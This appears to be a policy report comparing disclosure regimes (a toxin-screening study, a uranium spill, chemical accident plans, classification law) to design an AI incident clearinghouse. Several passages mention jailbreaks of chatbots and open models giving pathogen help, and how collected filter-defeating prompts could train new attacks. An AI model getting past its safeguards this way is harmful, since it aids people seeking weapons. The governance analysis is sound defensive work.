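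This follow-up is useful but not independent. All 12 contributors to the original project are among its 13 authors, and several work for organizations that make screening software or sell DNA. Alexanian is an author of both studies and works for IBBIS, which controls access to the data. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, which is fair with respect to Microsoft and the DNA companies. But if a skeptic applied for the data to show that the studies were wrong, IBBIS would be judging a request to examine its own employee's work. Nothing suggests that it would refuse unfairly, but it could remove the doubt by leaving such decisions to committee members who had no part in either study.

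The 2026 paper also identifies the four software developers by number instead of name. This stops a criminal from identifying the weakest product, but it also gives DNA companies no help in choosing the strongest. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the variation in performance is a risk for companies selecting a tool. The names could go to DNA companies privately, much as a software maker might warn its customers before warning the public.

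### Why access worked for the toxin study and not for bird flu

The toxin team had far more time than the US officials handling the flu papers, who had to invent an access system within a few months while two journals waited and newspapers covered the dispute. The toxin team worked for more than a year before it published anything, and the screening companies had updated their software well before publication. The delay therefore did defenders little harm. The flu researchers, by contrast, argued that health agencies needed their findings immediately to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses.

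The two cases also differed in who might request the withheld details. Flu laboratories and health ministries worldwide could claim to need the H5N1 methods, and refusing one might have offended a government whose help the WHO needed in the next outbreak. The restricted toxin data is useful mainly to people who build or test screening software, a much smaller group that largely knew one another already. A committee can handle requests from a few dozen specialists without deciding which countries to trust.

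IBBIS also has a legal advantage over a US agency, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to a private organization in Geneva. A clearinghouse that keeps its own files lacks this protection, but it could ask an outside nonprofit to hold the most hazardous ones if the law allowed it and someone audited the nonprofit. This would make leaks less likely but oversight harder, since journalists and the public could not use the act to find out what the nonprofit held or whether it was refusing people for bad reasons. Export rules depend on the information and who receives it, so moving a file to a nonprofit does not necessarily remove the need for a license.

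The toxin study made sense without the restricted parts. Readers can learn from the published paper that the software missed many variants and improved after the fix, without seeing any sequences. In the flu papers, the genetic changes and the way the scientists produced them were a large part of the result. Removing them would have left little more than the finding that such a virus was possible, which was arguably the most dangerous idea in the papers and had been public since 2011.

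The toxin case was therefore easier, and its success does not show that the same system would have worked for the redacted flu papers. Its restrictions may also protect less than they seem to. If an expert could repeat the experiment within hours, withholding the sequences mainly slows down people with less skill. A clearinghouse could ask the same questions about an AI incident report in advance: whether a fix exists, how many people need the detail, and whether the record still makes sense without it. For a jailbreak of a company's own chatbot, there is usually a fix, few people need the detail, and the record makes sense without it. A jailbreak of a downloadable model that gives reliable help with a pathogen would be hard to fix, and many people might need the detail, so it would resemble the flu papers more than the toxin study.

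### Graded access to biological data and tools

Several proposals from 2026 would set access rules before a dispute starts. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends tiered access to biological AI tools, with checks on users, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). This would restrict the tool that produces a dangerous design as well as the paper that describes one. It would come too late to restrict the open-source models in the toxin study, which anyone can already download.

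Others would restrict the data used to train such tools. The proposed Biosecurity Data Level framework sorts pathogen data into five tiers by how much the data would help an AI model acquire a dangerous ability. Restrictions tighten with each tier, and the framework includes rules for newly created data. Its supporters reason that computing power and programming skill are widely available, while some kinds of data are still scarce.

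Jaime Yassif of NTI also supports tiers, with protections based on risk. Research and public health systems already rely on much of the existing data, so Yassif would concentrate on the very large datasets that scientists will create in the coming years to train more powerful models. It is still unclear whether the controls must cover only data on germs that infect people or much more of biology. Narrow controls could miss data that turns out to be useful for weapons, but under broad ones, researchers on thousands of harmless projects would have to apply for permission.

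Sorting data by what an AI model could learn from it raises a problem that the flu board did not have to consider, because ten thousand similar records could train a model even if a single one is of no use to a human reader. An AI incident repository could face this problem if it published many short descriptions of prompts that had defeated safety filters. Each description might be too vague to copy, but together they could help someone train a program to write new prompts that do the same. The repository could let anyone read individual records but require an application to download that field in bulk.

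### Reporting AI-related biological threats

AI companies have begun to disclose biological cases voluntarily. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) writes that Anthropic released a report in September 2026 on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder, a physician, objects that Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily and that no law required such safeguards.

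A government channel would have to handle the details a company leaves out of its public report. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information, starting with biology. Companies would report suspicious behavior by users, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, the government would tell them what real weapons programs are trying to obtain, which would help them build better filters. The center would also advise on whether particular data would be hazardous to release.

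To limit the secrecy, the center Hersman proposes would write less classified versions of its reports for wider sharing and lower the classification of its material after set periods. The type H authors set no such schedule, and their only condition for release was the discovery of a treatment. The proposal also includes firewalls to keep regulators and police from using the reports to punish the companies that file them.

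Even so, few people would see the full reports. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, with one-time briefings for some others. Many AI companies employ foreign scientists, and university researchers abroad would be even less likely to get access. In the type H case, a mistaken claim went uncorrected until another laboratory could test it. A classified claim that a chatbot had provided dangerous help could go uncorrected for much longer, because few people in the cleared group would have both the expertise and a reason to doubt it. The center could reduce that risk by clearing several independent biologists in advance and asking them to challenge its assessments.

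The legal problem from 2012 remains. Hersman warns that nonproliferation and export laws can expose an AI company to civil and even criminal penalties for passing on sensitive weapons-related findings, so reporting nothing may be safer for the company. She suggests legal protection for companies that report in good faith, like the protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, though some of it may require new legislation. Congress would also need to cover the next step, when the center passes a hazardous detail to an independent scientist for checking. Otherwise, the government could receive the detail legally but have no workable way to share it, as happened with the flu papers.

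## The 2006 uranium spill that a US regulator kept secret

The advisers who reviewed the bird flu papers first wanted to remove the methods and publish the rest. From 2004 to 2007, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, withheld most of its documents about two uranium plants because some could have helped a terrorist. These included the records of the 2006 spill, which could have killed a worker.

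### The spill in Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, makes reactor fuel for the US Navy from highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. It also dilutes highly enriched uranium to make fuel for commercial reactors. The NRC's letter to the company, *Processing of Special Nuclear Material Currently in the BLEU Preparation Facility Systems* (2006), confirms that the accident happened in the dilution facility on March 6, 2006.

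Workers had drained some filters to move the glovebox that held them, and did not reseal the system tightly. During the next transfer, about 35 liters (9 gallons) of uranium solution leaked into the glovebox and drained onto the floor. According to NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006; Dissemination of Information* (2007), workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before. Supervisors did not fully investigate because they assumed the liquid was natural uranium left over from early tests.

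The danger was criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. It can release enough radiation to kill people nearby, though it would not have exploded like a bomb. The risk depends partly on the liquid's shape, because a smaller share of neutrons escapes from a deep pool than from a thin puddle before splitting more atoms. Nothing prevented solution from building up in the glovebox, and the floor had an old elevator pit 8 to 10 inches deep. The NRC concluded that criticality was possible in both places and would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill.

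No solution collected in the pit, and nobody was hurt. The NRC wrote that the total volume of the transfer would have been more than enough for criticality "in different circumstances". Its report to Congress does not give the solution's concentration, so an outside physicist could not calculate from the report how close the plant came to criticality.

The company's first report, filed the next evening, described the safety significance as "very low" because the drains had worked and kept the liquid shallow. Six days later the company reported the elevator pit, where it had no controls to stop leaked liquid from collecting. The public could not read either report until May 2008, when the NRC released both in its *Event Notification Report for May 12, 2008* (2008).

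The NRC sent an inspection team and carried out three reviews before it let that part of the plant restart. The New York Times' *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* reported a seven-month closure. The company removed the glovebox and filled the pit with concrete.

On February 21, 2007, the NRC changed the plant's license through an order based on a mediated settlement. The company had to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture, repeat the assessment about two years later, and improve how it tracked changes to equipment. In return, the agency agreed not to cite the company for the spill or for several other violations. According to NRC's *Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc.; Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order* (2007), both sides accepted that earlier enforcement had not stopped violations from recurring.

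### The "official use only" policy

The secrecy began with the Office of Naval Reactors, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the Navy's reactors. In May 2004 it sent the NRC a classified letter objecting to information on the agency's website about Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, a Virginia company that also makes naval fuel. The two sites together could store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of nuclear weapons, according to *GAO Report*, an article by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct.

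In August 2004 the NRC started marking its correspondence with both companies about naval work "official use only", a label for unclassified information that the agency keeps from the public. It also removed 1,740 archived documents from its public library. An October 2005 staff plan (Pierson 2005, *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public*) applied the label to "all future documentation" on the two companies, with a few exceptions. The stated reason was that harmless-looking facts could help a terrorist who combined them.

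One of the exceptions was the dilution project, where the spill later happened. The plan called for staff to review inspection reports on that project case by case, but the NRC still labeled its inspection report on the spill "official use only". The agency's chairman explained in Klein (2007) that some information about the dilution facility could raise similar security concerns.

The policy had no end date, and the NRC had no plans to restore access to the sensitive documents. The plan's prepared answers suggested that people who already had copies destroy them. Anyone could still file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but a resident would first have had to suspect that there were documents to request.

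The policy was itself marked "official use only". Klein's reasons included that the memo setting out the policy referred to a classified letter and described which document collections would have sensitive information removed. These were reasons to redact parts of the memo, but the agency could have announced, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, that it was withholding records on two plants.

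It is also unclear who was responsible for the policy. Klein wrote that agency staff established it and informed the commissioners, but according to the 2005 plan, the commissioners had directed the removal of documents.

### What residents and Congress did not know

Some officials did know about the spill. Tennessee's radiation agency received the inspection report in June 2006. The NRC's resident inspector talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the accident, but the mayor apparently received nothing in writing that a resident could have requested. Local emergency and public health officials were not told, according to Facing South's *NRC public disclosure policy change* (2007).

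Congress learned of the spill in April 2007, more than 13 months after it happened. A 1974 law requires the NRC to report its most significant events to Congress, and the agency now does so annually. The secrecy policy could not override that duty, but it nearly made the report much less useful. The staff's *Draft Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* gave the place as "location withheld for security reasons" and misdated the spill May 4.

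The New York Times credits Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners, with getting the plant named. He pointed out in a public memo that an informed reader could identify it from other public documents. The draft made this easier by including a sentence that placed the spill at a dilution facility licensed on January 13, 2004. The published version named the plant and left out that sentence.

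Local television reported the spill on May 8, according to NRC's *News re*, a list of press coverage. Within days, a local newspaper published an editorial urging the company to be more open about incidents. The Associated Press then uncovered the secrecy policy, according to CBS News.

By that time residents had already lost their right to request a hearing on the February order. Those affected had 20 days to do so, but the order and the notice of that right were both "official use only", and the deadline passed in mid-March, before the public knew about the accident. When the NRC published the order on July 30 and gave people another 20 days, it received six requests. Klein acknowledged that the agency "did not explicitly address" hearing rights when it adopted the policy. Under the policy, the agency still announced some major licensing decisions, but not most of the license changes and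 proposed enforcement actions at the two plants. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) counts 45 license amendments that the policy covered.

Secrecy also protected the settlement from criticism until it was final. Bart Stupak, who chaired the committee's investigations panel, later wanted a clearer explanation of why the agency had not sought a fine for one of the most serious safety violations of 2006. The agency may have had a good reason, since earlier enforcement had not worked and an outside review might do more. The case does not show that a fine or earlier publicity would have made the plant safer, because the NRC had already made the company deal with the immediate danger.

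The accident became public because it was serious enough for the annual report. This is a reason to give a clearinghouse a separate duty to tell legislators about serious AI incidents, including those whose details it withholds. We cannot tell from this one case how often blanket secrecy hides accidents, because most would not be serious enough for such a report.

### Details that could and could not help an attacker

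The NRC's records on the plant contained both kinds of detail:

| Detail | Would it have helped a thief or attacker? |
|---|---|
| The spill's date and place, and the possible harm to workers | No |
| An unsealed line and earlier reports of yellow liquid | Hardly |
| The settlement, the required safety review and the lack of a fine | No |
| Guards who skipped a vehicle search, and uranium left unsecured or unattended | Yes, until the plant corrected the problem |
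| Where the plant kept its uranium and how it moved it | Yes |

Naming the plant was harmless because the NRC's prepared answers for the public already identified its town and confirmed that it was licensed to hold weapons-usable material.

The February order listed the safety failures behind the spill alongside security failures: the skipped vehicle search, four dates on which nuclear material was not properly secured or attended, and a failed exercise against mock attackers two days after the spill. The agency might have had a reason to withhold the security items in February 2007, but it could have cut them and published the rest while residents still had time to request a hearing. By July it had decided that the order did not identify "current security issues" and published all of it.

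A policy that covers a whole file is appealing in large part because staff don't have to make these distinctions. They only have to recognize the name of the plant. Because it made no such distinctions, the policy also hid an incident in which BWX Technologies dropped a component into a tank of water, and a report about a missing package of thorium that turned up at a shipping agent.

The NRC needed to cut very little from the event reports it released in May 2008. In a report on a small fire at Nuclear Fuel Services in July 2004, it deleted a few words about equipment but left in what had caught fire, the damage and the fact that nobody was hurt. In other reports it removed building numbers and the number of uranium drums in a shipment. The two reports on the 2006 spill have no marked deletions.

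### The commission's defense

Klein argued that the two plants were unlike most fuel plants, which handle uranium that is much harder to turn into a weapon. The Office of Naval Reactors had also given specific examples of how public documents could create security risks. And the records of the spill described how the plant handled highly enriched uranium inside its most secure area.

The agency's critics accepted much of this. In a letter, the House committee's two leading Republicans agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information, but objected that it was also withholding many documents "of no security significance" (Barton, 2007). The committee's Democratic leaders made a similar complaint on the same day. A week later, committee staff with security clearances read the classified letter behind the policy, and the Democrats still welcomed the policy's end in September.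 At least their staff had seen the evidence of a threat, so their objection would be hard to attribute to ignorance of the danger.

The best argument for withholding whole files is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. One document might give the location of a storage room and another might reveal when guards leave it, though neither would be much use alone. But nearly any document could be part of such a combination, so staff who followed this argument would have no clear point at which to stop withholding. Removing building numbers and quantities, as the NRC did later, makes documents harder to combine while leaving the account of an accident readable.

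Nobody can tell from this case whether the secrecy prevented a theft. No one is known to have stolen uranium from the plant during those years, but that would probably have been true without the policy.

### From blanket withholding to redaction

The commissioners ordered a review of the policy on June 22, 2007, about six weeks after the local news reports. On July 19, NRC (2007) announced the first releases, including the February order, a performance review of the plant, and a redacted transcript of a closed meeting with the company's managers.

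The commissioners overturned the policy on August 31. Staff had to review about 1,900 documents on the two companies dated 2004 or later and, after removing sensitive passages, release those that would give the public a record of the agency's oversight, such as inspection reports, orders and event reports. They would treat future documents the same way. NRC (2007) expected the work to take until May 2008. A clearinghouse that labels whole files secret will face a similar backlog if it later decides to release them. Marking hazardous passages as reports arrive would keep a public version nearly ready.

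The new order covered only documents from 2004 onward, and the announcement did not promise to restore older ones. The order therefore probably left out most of the 1,740 documents that the agency had removed from its archive in 2004.

The NRC still withheld at least one entire document after the change. In May 2009 Linda Modica, a member of the public, asked at a meeting what the company had learned from an incident in which radiation alarms for detecting criticality had lost power. The company's reply to the NRC, a letter written in January 2008, was in the agency's files. Ramsey (2009), in *Question from 5/6/09 meeting w/NFS*, told Modica that the agency had withheld the letter because it "contained some sensitive information". Under the 2007 directive, staff should have redacted that information and released the rest. In September, four months after the question, Ramsey (2009), in *Information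 requested during May 2009 public meeting*, apologized for the delay, but the letter was still not public.

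## Chemical accident plans in federal reading rooms

The NRC did not tell the public that it had restricted what people could read about two uranium plants. Congress openly settled a similar question about chemical plants with a 1999 law, which required the government to assess both the danger and the benefit of publication before it wrote rules on access.

### The dispute over posting the scenarios

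In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with several laws on chemical accidents. Under one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required every plant holding large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to file a risk management plan. About 15,000 plants had filed one by 2000.

Each plan includes one or more accident scenarios. In a worst-case scenario, the plant assumes it releases the largest amount of a chemical held in any single vessel or pipe. It then estimates how far the chemical could travel and still do serious harm, how many people live within that distance, and whether the area includes schools or hospitals. For example, a hypothetical water plant might report that a ruptured chlorine tank would endanger 40,000 people up to three miles away.

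EPA intended to post the plans online. It had decided against requiring specific new safety measures partly because it expected publicity to push plants to reduce their risks. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. The Environmental Defense Fund answered in *Chemical Accident Data Can Help Make Communities Safer* that the data did not explain how to cause an accident.

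EPA relented in November 1998 and left the scenarios out of what it posted, according to conference notes from the American Corporate Counsel Association (1999). But the Freedom of Information Act still seemed to oblige the agency to release them electronically to anyone who asked, and who could then have posted them. U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) blocked such releases for at least a year. In that time the president had to obtain assessments of how much posting the scenarios on the internet would add to the risk of terrorism and crime, and of how far public disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The president then had to issue rules that minimized both the risk of accidents and the added risk of terrorism and crime.

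President Clinton assigned the first assessment to the attorney general and the second to the head of EPA. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so each side of the dispute assessed the evidence for its own position. The two agencies compared the results only when they wrote the rules together.

### Evidence for the two assessments

The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "real and credible", and that the scenarios would give them "one-stop shopping" for targets. As EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the proposed rule, explains, the assessment sorted the details by their value to an attacker:

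- The distance a chemical would travel and the people and buildings within it were the most useful, because an attacker could compare plants and choose the deadliest.
- The name and amount of the chemical, the speed of the release and the failure that caused it gave a rough idea of how to trigger one.
- The safety systems that would limit a release were the least useful, or were already easy to find elsewhere.

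Nobody had yet succeeded in causing such a release in the United States. The assessment relied on two recent American plots that law enforcement had stopped, and on attacks abroad, including some in Bosnia. These cases show that people had thought of causing a release and that explosives can do it. They provide little evidence about the effect of publication because, as commenters on the proposed rule pointed out, the American plotters already had personal knowledge of the plants they chose.

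EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) had better evidence of harm. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants had about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and caused more than $1 billion in direct damage. But EPA could argue only by analogy that publication would prevent accidents. It pointed to the government's public inventory of plants' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988, the first full year after data collection began, while industrial production had risen 28%. Plants that the press had labeled the worst polluters had cut their emissions more than others.

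Industry critics attributed the decline mainly to costs, technology and other regulations. Plants with unusually high emissions might also have returned to more normal levels without any publicity. EPA had a partial answer, since plants with fairly low emissions also made larger cuts if they had received bad press. It is still hard to extend these findings from emissions to accidents, because a plant can show lower emissions every year but a safer tank produces no visible result.

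EPA's most useful finding was that people looked up chemical information online far more often than they requested it from local emergency planning committees. The roughly 3,200 committees, which hold chemical records for their areas, received about 3,500 requests a year in total, or about one each. Scorecard, an environmental group's website that ranked plants by their emissions, had more than half a million page views a month. A page view takes less effort than a request, but the gap was large enough to give EPA good reason to expect that few people would seek out paper records.

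Neither assessment included an estimate of how many lives were at stake. In the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA explained that they had little time and no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack.

A rough calculation shows how precise such an estimate would have to be. The accidents killed 33 people in five years, or 6.6 a year. Suppose that publication would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 0.66 a year, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Publication would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.066 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500. The tenth and the 1,000 are invented, and the calculation ignores injuries, but no agency could measure a change that small.

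The agencies chose caution because they expected an attack to do far more damage than a typical accident. They also noted that the danger would begin as soon as the scenarios were online, while the safety benefits would take time. This difference in timing was a good reason for a delay in 2000, but it is a weak reason for restrictions that are still in force 26 years later.

### The access tiers

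Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) contains the resulting rules:

| Reader | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Ten technical entries from each scenario, such as the chemical's concentration, the wind speed and the safety systems considered | None |
| Anyone online, by phone or by mail | Whether an address might be in the danger zone of at least one plant | None |
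| Anyone in a federal reading room | Complete scenarios on paper for up to 10 plants per calendar month, anywhere in the country | Government photo ID, a signature and a signed statement that they are within the limit; no copying or removal |
| People who live or work nearby, in a federal reading room | Complete scenarios for all plants in their local committee's area, and for plants whose danger zones reach it | Proof of home or workplace and a signature; no copying or removal |
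| Anyone, through a local committee or state agency that offers access | The same local scenarios | No ID, limit or record required of local agencies; no copying or removal |
| Federal officials | Complete scenarios for any plant, normally in electronic form | Only for preventing, planning for or responding to accidents |
| State and local officials, including volunteer firefighters | The same for their own state, and for other states on request | As for federal officials |
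| Qualified researchers | Complete scenarios, including the plants' names | No release to the public |

The ten online entries leave out the chemical's name, the amount released, the distance and the number of people at risk. They include the safety systems because other parts of the plans already revealed nearly the same facts, so withholding them would have protected very little. An incident repository also needs to judge each detail by how much it would help someone cause harm beyond what is already public.

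The monthly limit makes it hard to compare many plants. At ten plans a month, one person would need 125 years to read 15,000, although 125 people could do it in a year. The limit does not stop someone who already has a particular plant in mind. The main obstacle for that person is the ID check, which the agencies expected to deter criminals because they prefer not to leave a record. The rooms keep sign-in records for no more than three years and generally may not index them by name, so enforcing the limit on someone who visits several rooms depends mostly on that person's own signed statement.

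Officials may tell the public what a scenario contains, but they may not hand out the pages or an equivalent copy. For example, the mayor of the town with the invented water plant could announce that a leak might endanger 40,000 people. Officials also may not publish a state or national ranking of named plants. Fines for willful violations can total up to $1 million for offenses in a single year. In 2000, EPA found that many local officials were refusing to obtain the data because they feared disclosing it by accident. The final rules therefore state that sharing the facts in another format is not a crime. A clearinghouse that threatens its partners with penalties should give them similar examples of what they may say.

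The ban on rankings still allows totals. In 2003 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that 123 plants had toxic worst-case scenarios in which more than a million people could be at risk. This total showed readers the scale of the danger without listing plants that could be targeted.

### Use of the reading rooms and effects on safety

The government set up 55 reading rooms, according to a 2025 EPA notice reproduced by FR Tracker. Few people seem to use them. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* gives EPA's estimate of 385 respondents a year to the access rules, including government agencies as well as the public. Even if all 385 were visitors, each room would average seven a year. The estimate is a forecast for a paperwork review, not a count, but it fits what EPA had learned about paper records before the rooms opened.

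EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the plan rules, acknowledges that the rooms are few and generally far from the communities at risk. (It also gives the limit as ten plants a year, but the regulation still allows ten a month.) Local committees cannot fully make up for this poor access, since about a third of them were inactive or of unknown status in a 2023 survey.

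Nobody appears to have tested directly whether access to the scenarios made plants safer. Reported accidents fell from 147 at 12,396 plants in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023, a drop of about 40% in accidents per plant. The scenarios were in reading rooms throughout that period, so the decline cannot show what wider publication would have achieved.

The evidence on attacks is just as hard to interpret. EPA cites a database of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical plants. It includes no terrorist event at a North American processing plant after the 1970s. The restrictions may have helped, or very few people may have wanted to attack such plants. EPA also wrote that it knew of no new data linking the availability of sensitive plan information to crime or deliberate releases.

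### The public data tool

The 1999 law restricted only the scenarios, but EPA kept the rest of its plan database off the internet for years. In 2017 it required plants to give unrestricted hazard information to anyone within 45 days of a request. It repealed that requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's assessment from 2000, and restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant.

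On March 1, 2024, EPA also opened the Risk Management Public Data Tool, a website with most of the information in the plans but not the scenarios. EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* described it as a way to review facts such as the names of a plant's regulated chemicals. The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported that the agency took the tool down late on a Friday in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists demanded its removal. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argued that restoring it would save lives.

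In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring the tool back in reduced form and make it a legal requirement. It would show each plant's regulated chemicals, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency contacts and scheduled exercises. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or plant name. In exchange, plants would no longer have to answer requests themselves.

Losing the map would probably inconvenience residents more than attackers. An attacker who wants a national list could use a simple program to search all of the country's roughly 3,100 counties in an afternoon. A resident near a county line might not think to search the county next door.

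Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, object that EPA's security argument still depends on the 2000 assessment. The criticism is fair, since the agency has had 26 years to collect better evidence. Their account of the March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, is less convincing. They say neighbors and first responders had no access to the refinery's plan because the tool was offline, but fire departments can get complete plans from EPA, and the tool never included the accident scenarios. The neighbors did lose a quick way to check which chemicals the refinery held.

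The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued in its comment that the Freedom of Information Act requires the government to disclose its own records but does not require plant owners to disclose theirs. The proposed tool would meet this objection, because EPA would do the publishing. EPA also asked for comments on closing the tool permanently, although it had acknowledged in 2022 that withholding the data might violate the act, which requires agencies to post records that people request repeatedly.

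According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, last updated on July 22, 2026, the tool was still offline and the final rule was pending. Congress's restrictions on the most hazardous part of the plans were working as intended, but the less hazardous parts had become harder to get.

### The intrusion into CISA's chemical security tool

The reading rooms' ID checks and monthly limits apply only to people who ask for access, so they don't protect the plans from someone who breaks into the system where the government keeps its own copy.

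CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ran a separate program against terrorism at chemical plants. Companies filed their reports through a website called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. By 2010 the government had used it to review more than 38,000 assessments of what an attack or accident at a plant could do, and had judged about 5,000 plants high-risk (DHS, 2010). High-risk plants also had to describe their weaknesses and security measures. These files could be more useful to an attacker than EPA's scenarios, which do not describe a plant's guards or locks.

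From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to a device, made by Ivanti, that let users connect to the tool remotely. On January 19, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same line of products. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days.

CISA announced in June 2024 that the intruder might have reached companies' chemical lists, vulnerability assessments and site security plans, as well as user accounts and details of workers whom the government had checked for links to terrorism. It found no evidence that anyone had copied data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and CISA said the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. The plants therefore probably escaped harm, but they waited about five months for the warning. If the intruder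 had copied their security plans, the plants would have spent those months relying on locks and patrols that an attacker could study.

CISA had not collected the workers' contact details, so it could not warn them itself. It notified the companies and asked them to tell the workers. But collecting less also meant that the intruder could not have found the workers' home addresses.

Much of the other material had little reason to be there. Congress had let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, so for six months CISA had been storing files for a program it could no longer enforce. Once the government had decided a plant was not high-risk, it needed little more than a record of that decision.

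A clearinghouse for AI incidents would be an attractive target too, since it might hold working exploits from many companies. Encryption with separately stored keys, as CISA used, should be a minimum requirement. The clearinghouse can also limit how much there is to steal by deleting exploits, or publishing them once that is safe. If it received 200 working exploits a year, a thief would find about 50 if each was kept for three months, but 2,000 if each was kept for ten years. Many of the older ones would no longer work, but some would still open servers that nobody had updated.

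For some incidents, the clearinghouse may not need a copy of the exploit. In the invented parcel carrier record, the server's maker needs the exact method to write a fix, while the clearinghouse needs to know which product is at fault, how serious the flaw is and when the fix will be ready. Clearinghouse staff could examine the method on the developer's premises, record the file's hash to reveal any later change, and leave the file there. The developer could still lose or delete the file, so the law would have to require it to keep the original for a fixed period. The developer would also need good enough security to protect the file.

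## Classified nuclear weapon information and tests of AI models

Anyone with a government ID can read a chemical plant's accident scenarios in a federal reading room. Classified information is open only to people who have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which generally means needing the information for government work. An AI incident record might require this much secrecy if, for example, a model gave a user correct details of a nuclear weapon.

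Two sets of rules could apply to an incident record that contains nuclear weapon information. An executive order governs most classified information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately restricts nuclear weapon designs, including those that private individuals work out for themselves.

### The limits of Executive Order 13526

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13526* in 2009, and it still appears to be in force. The eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, treated it as the governing order in a version current through July 28, 2026.

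An official may classify information under the order only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has classification authority, which starts with the president, the vice president and designated agency heads, who can delegate it in writing.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security.
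- The official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security.

An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

The condition about government ownership or control would prevent many AI incident records from being classified. Suppose Company A, the developer in the invented parcel carrier case, writes its own account of the break-in and sends a copy to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could ask an authorized official to classify the government's analysis and perhaps the copy in its files. But the order gives the official no clear power over Company A's original. The company could post it online the next day, and the classification would then restrict only the government's ability to share the report.

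The official must also choose a date or event that ends the classification. The event could be the release of a software fix, which would make classification a strict form of delayed publication. If the official cannot choose an earlier date, the default is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value normally lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Key design concepts of such weapons can stay classified for more than 50 years.

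The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, or to restrain competition. Classification is therefore not supposed to protect a regulator that ignored a warning or a developer worried about its reputation. Each classified document must normally state who classified it, why, when the classification ends and which passages it covers. On paper, these safeguards are much stronger than those for the "official use only" label that hid the 2006 uranium spill.

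They are harder to enforce from outside. People who lawfully hold the information can challenge its classification, and the order protects them from retaliation. Anyone else can request a declassification review, but must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. Both groups can appeal to a panel made up entirely of senior government officials, including some from the State, Defense and Justice departments. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the president. An agency may also classify an unreleased record after someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, but only if a senior official directs the decision.

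### Restricted Data in private hands

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data, whether or not the government owns it, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created.

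The Energy Department's current rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), make classification a little less automatic. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's director of classification decides. If a private person generated it without a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but need not reveal any details. The announcement resembles a withholding notice, except that it need not give a reason or a review date.

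The director weighs how much the information would help terrorists or foreign weapons programs against its value for public debate, education and the economy. The director also considers whether the information is already so well known among knowledgeable people that classifying it would discredit the classification system. The rules again forbid classifying information to hide errors or embarrassment. They also forbid using the Restricted Data category to withhold information that concerns only the environment or the health and safety of workers or the public.

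Restricted Data never becomes public automatically. The Department of Energy reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose that it declassify information.
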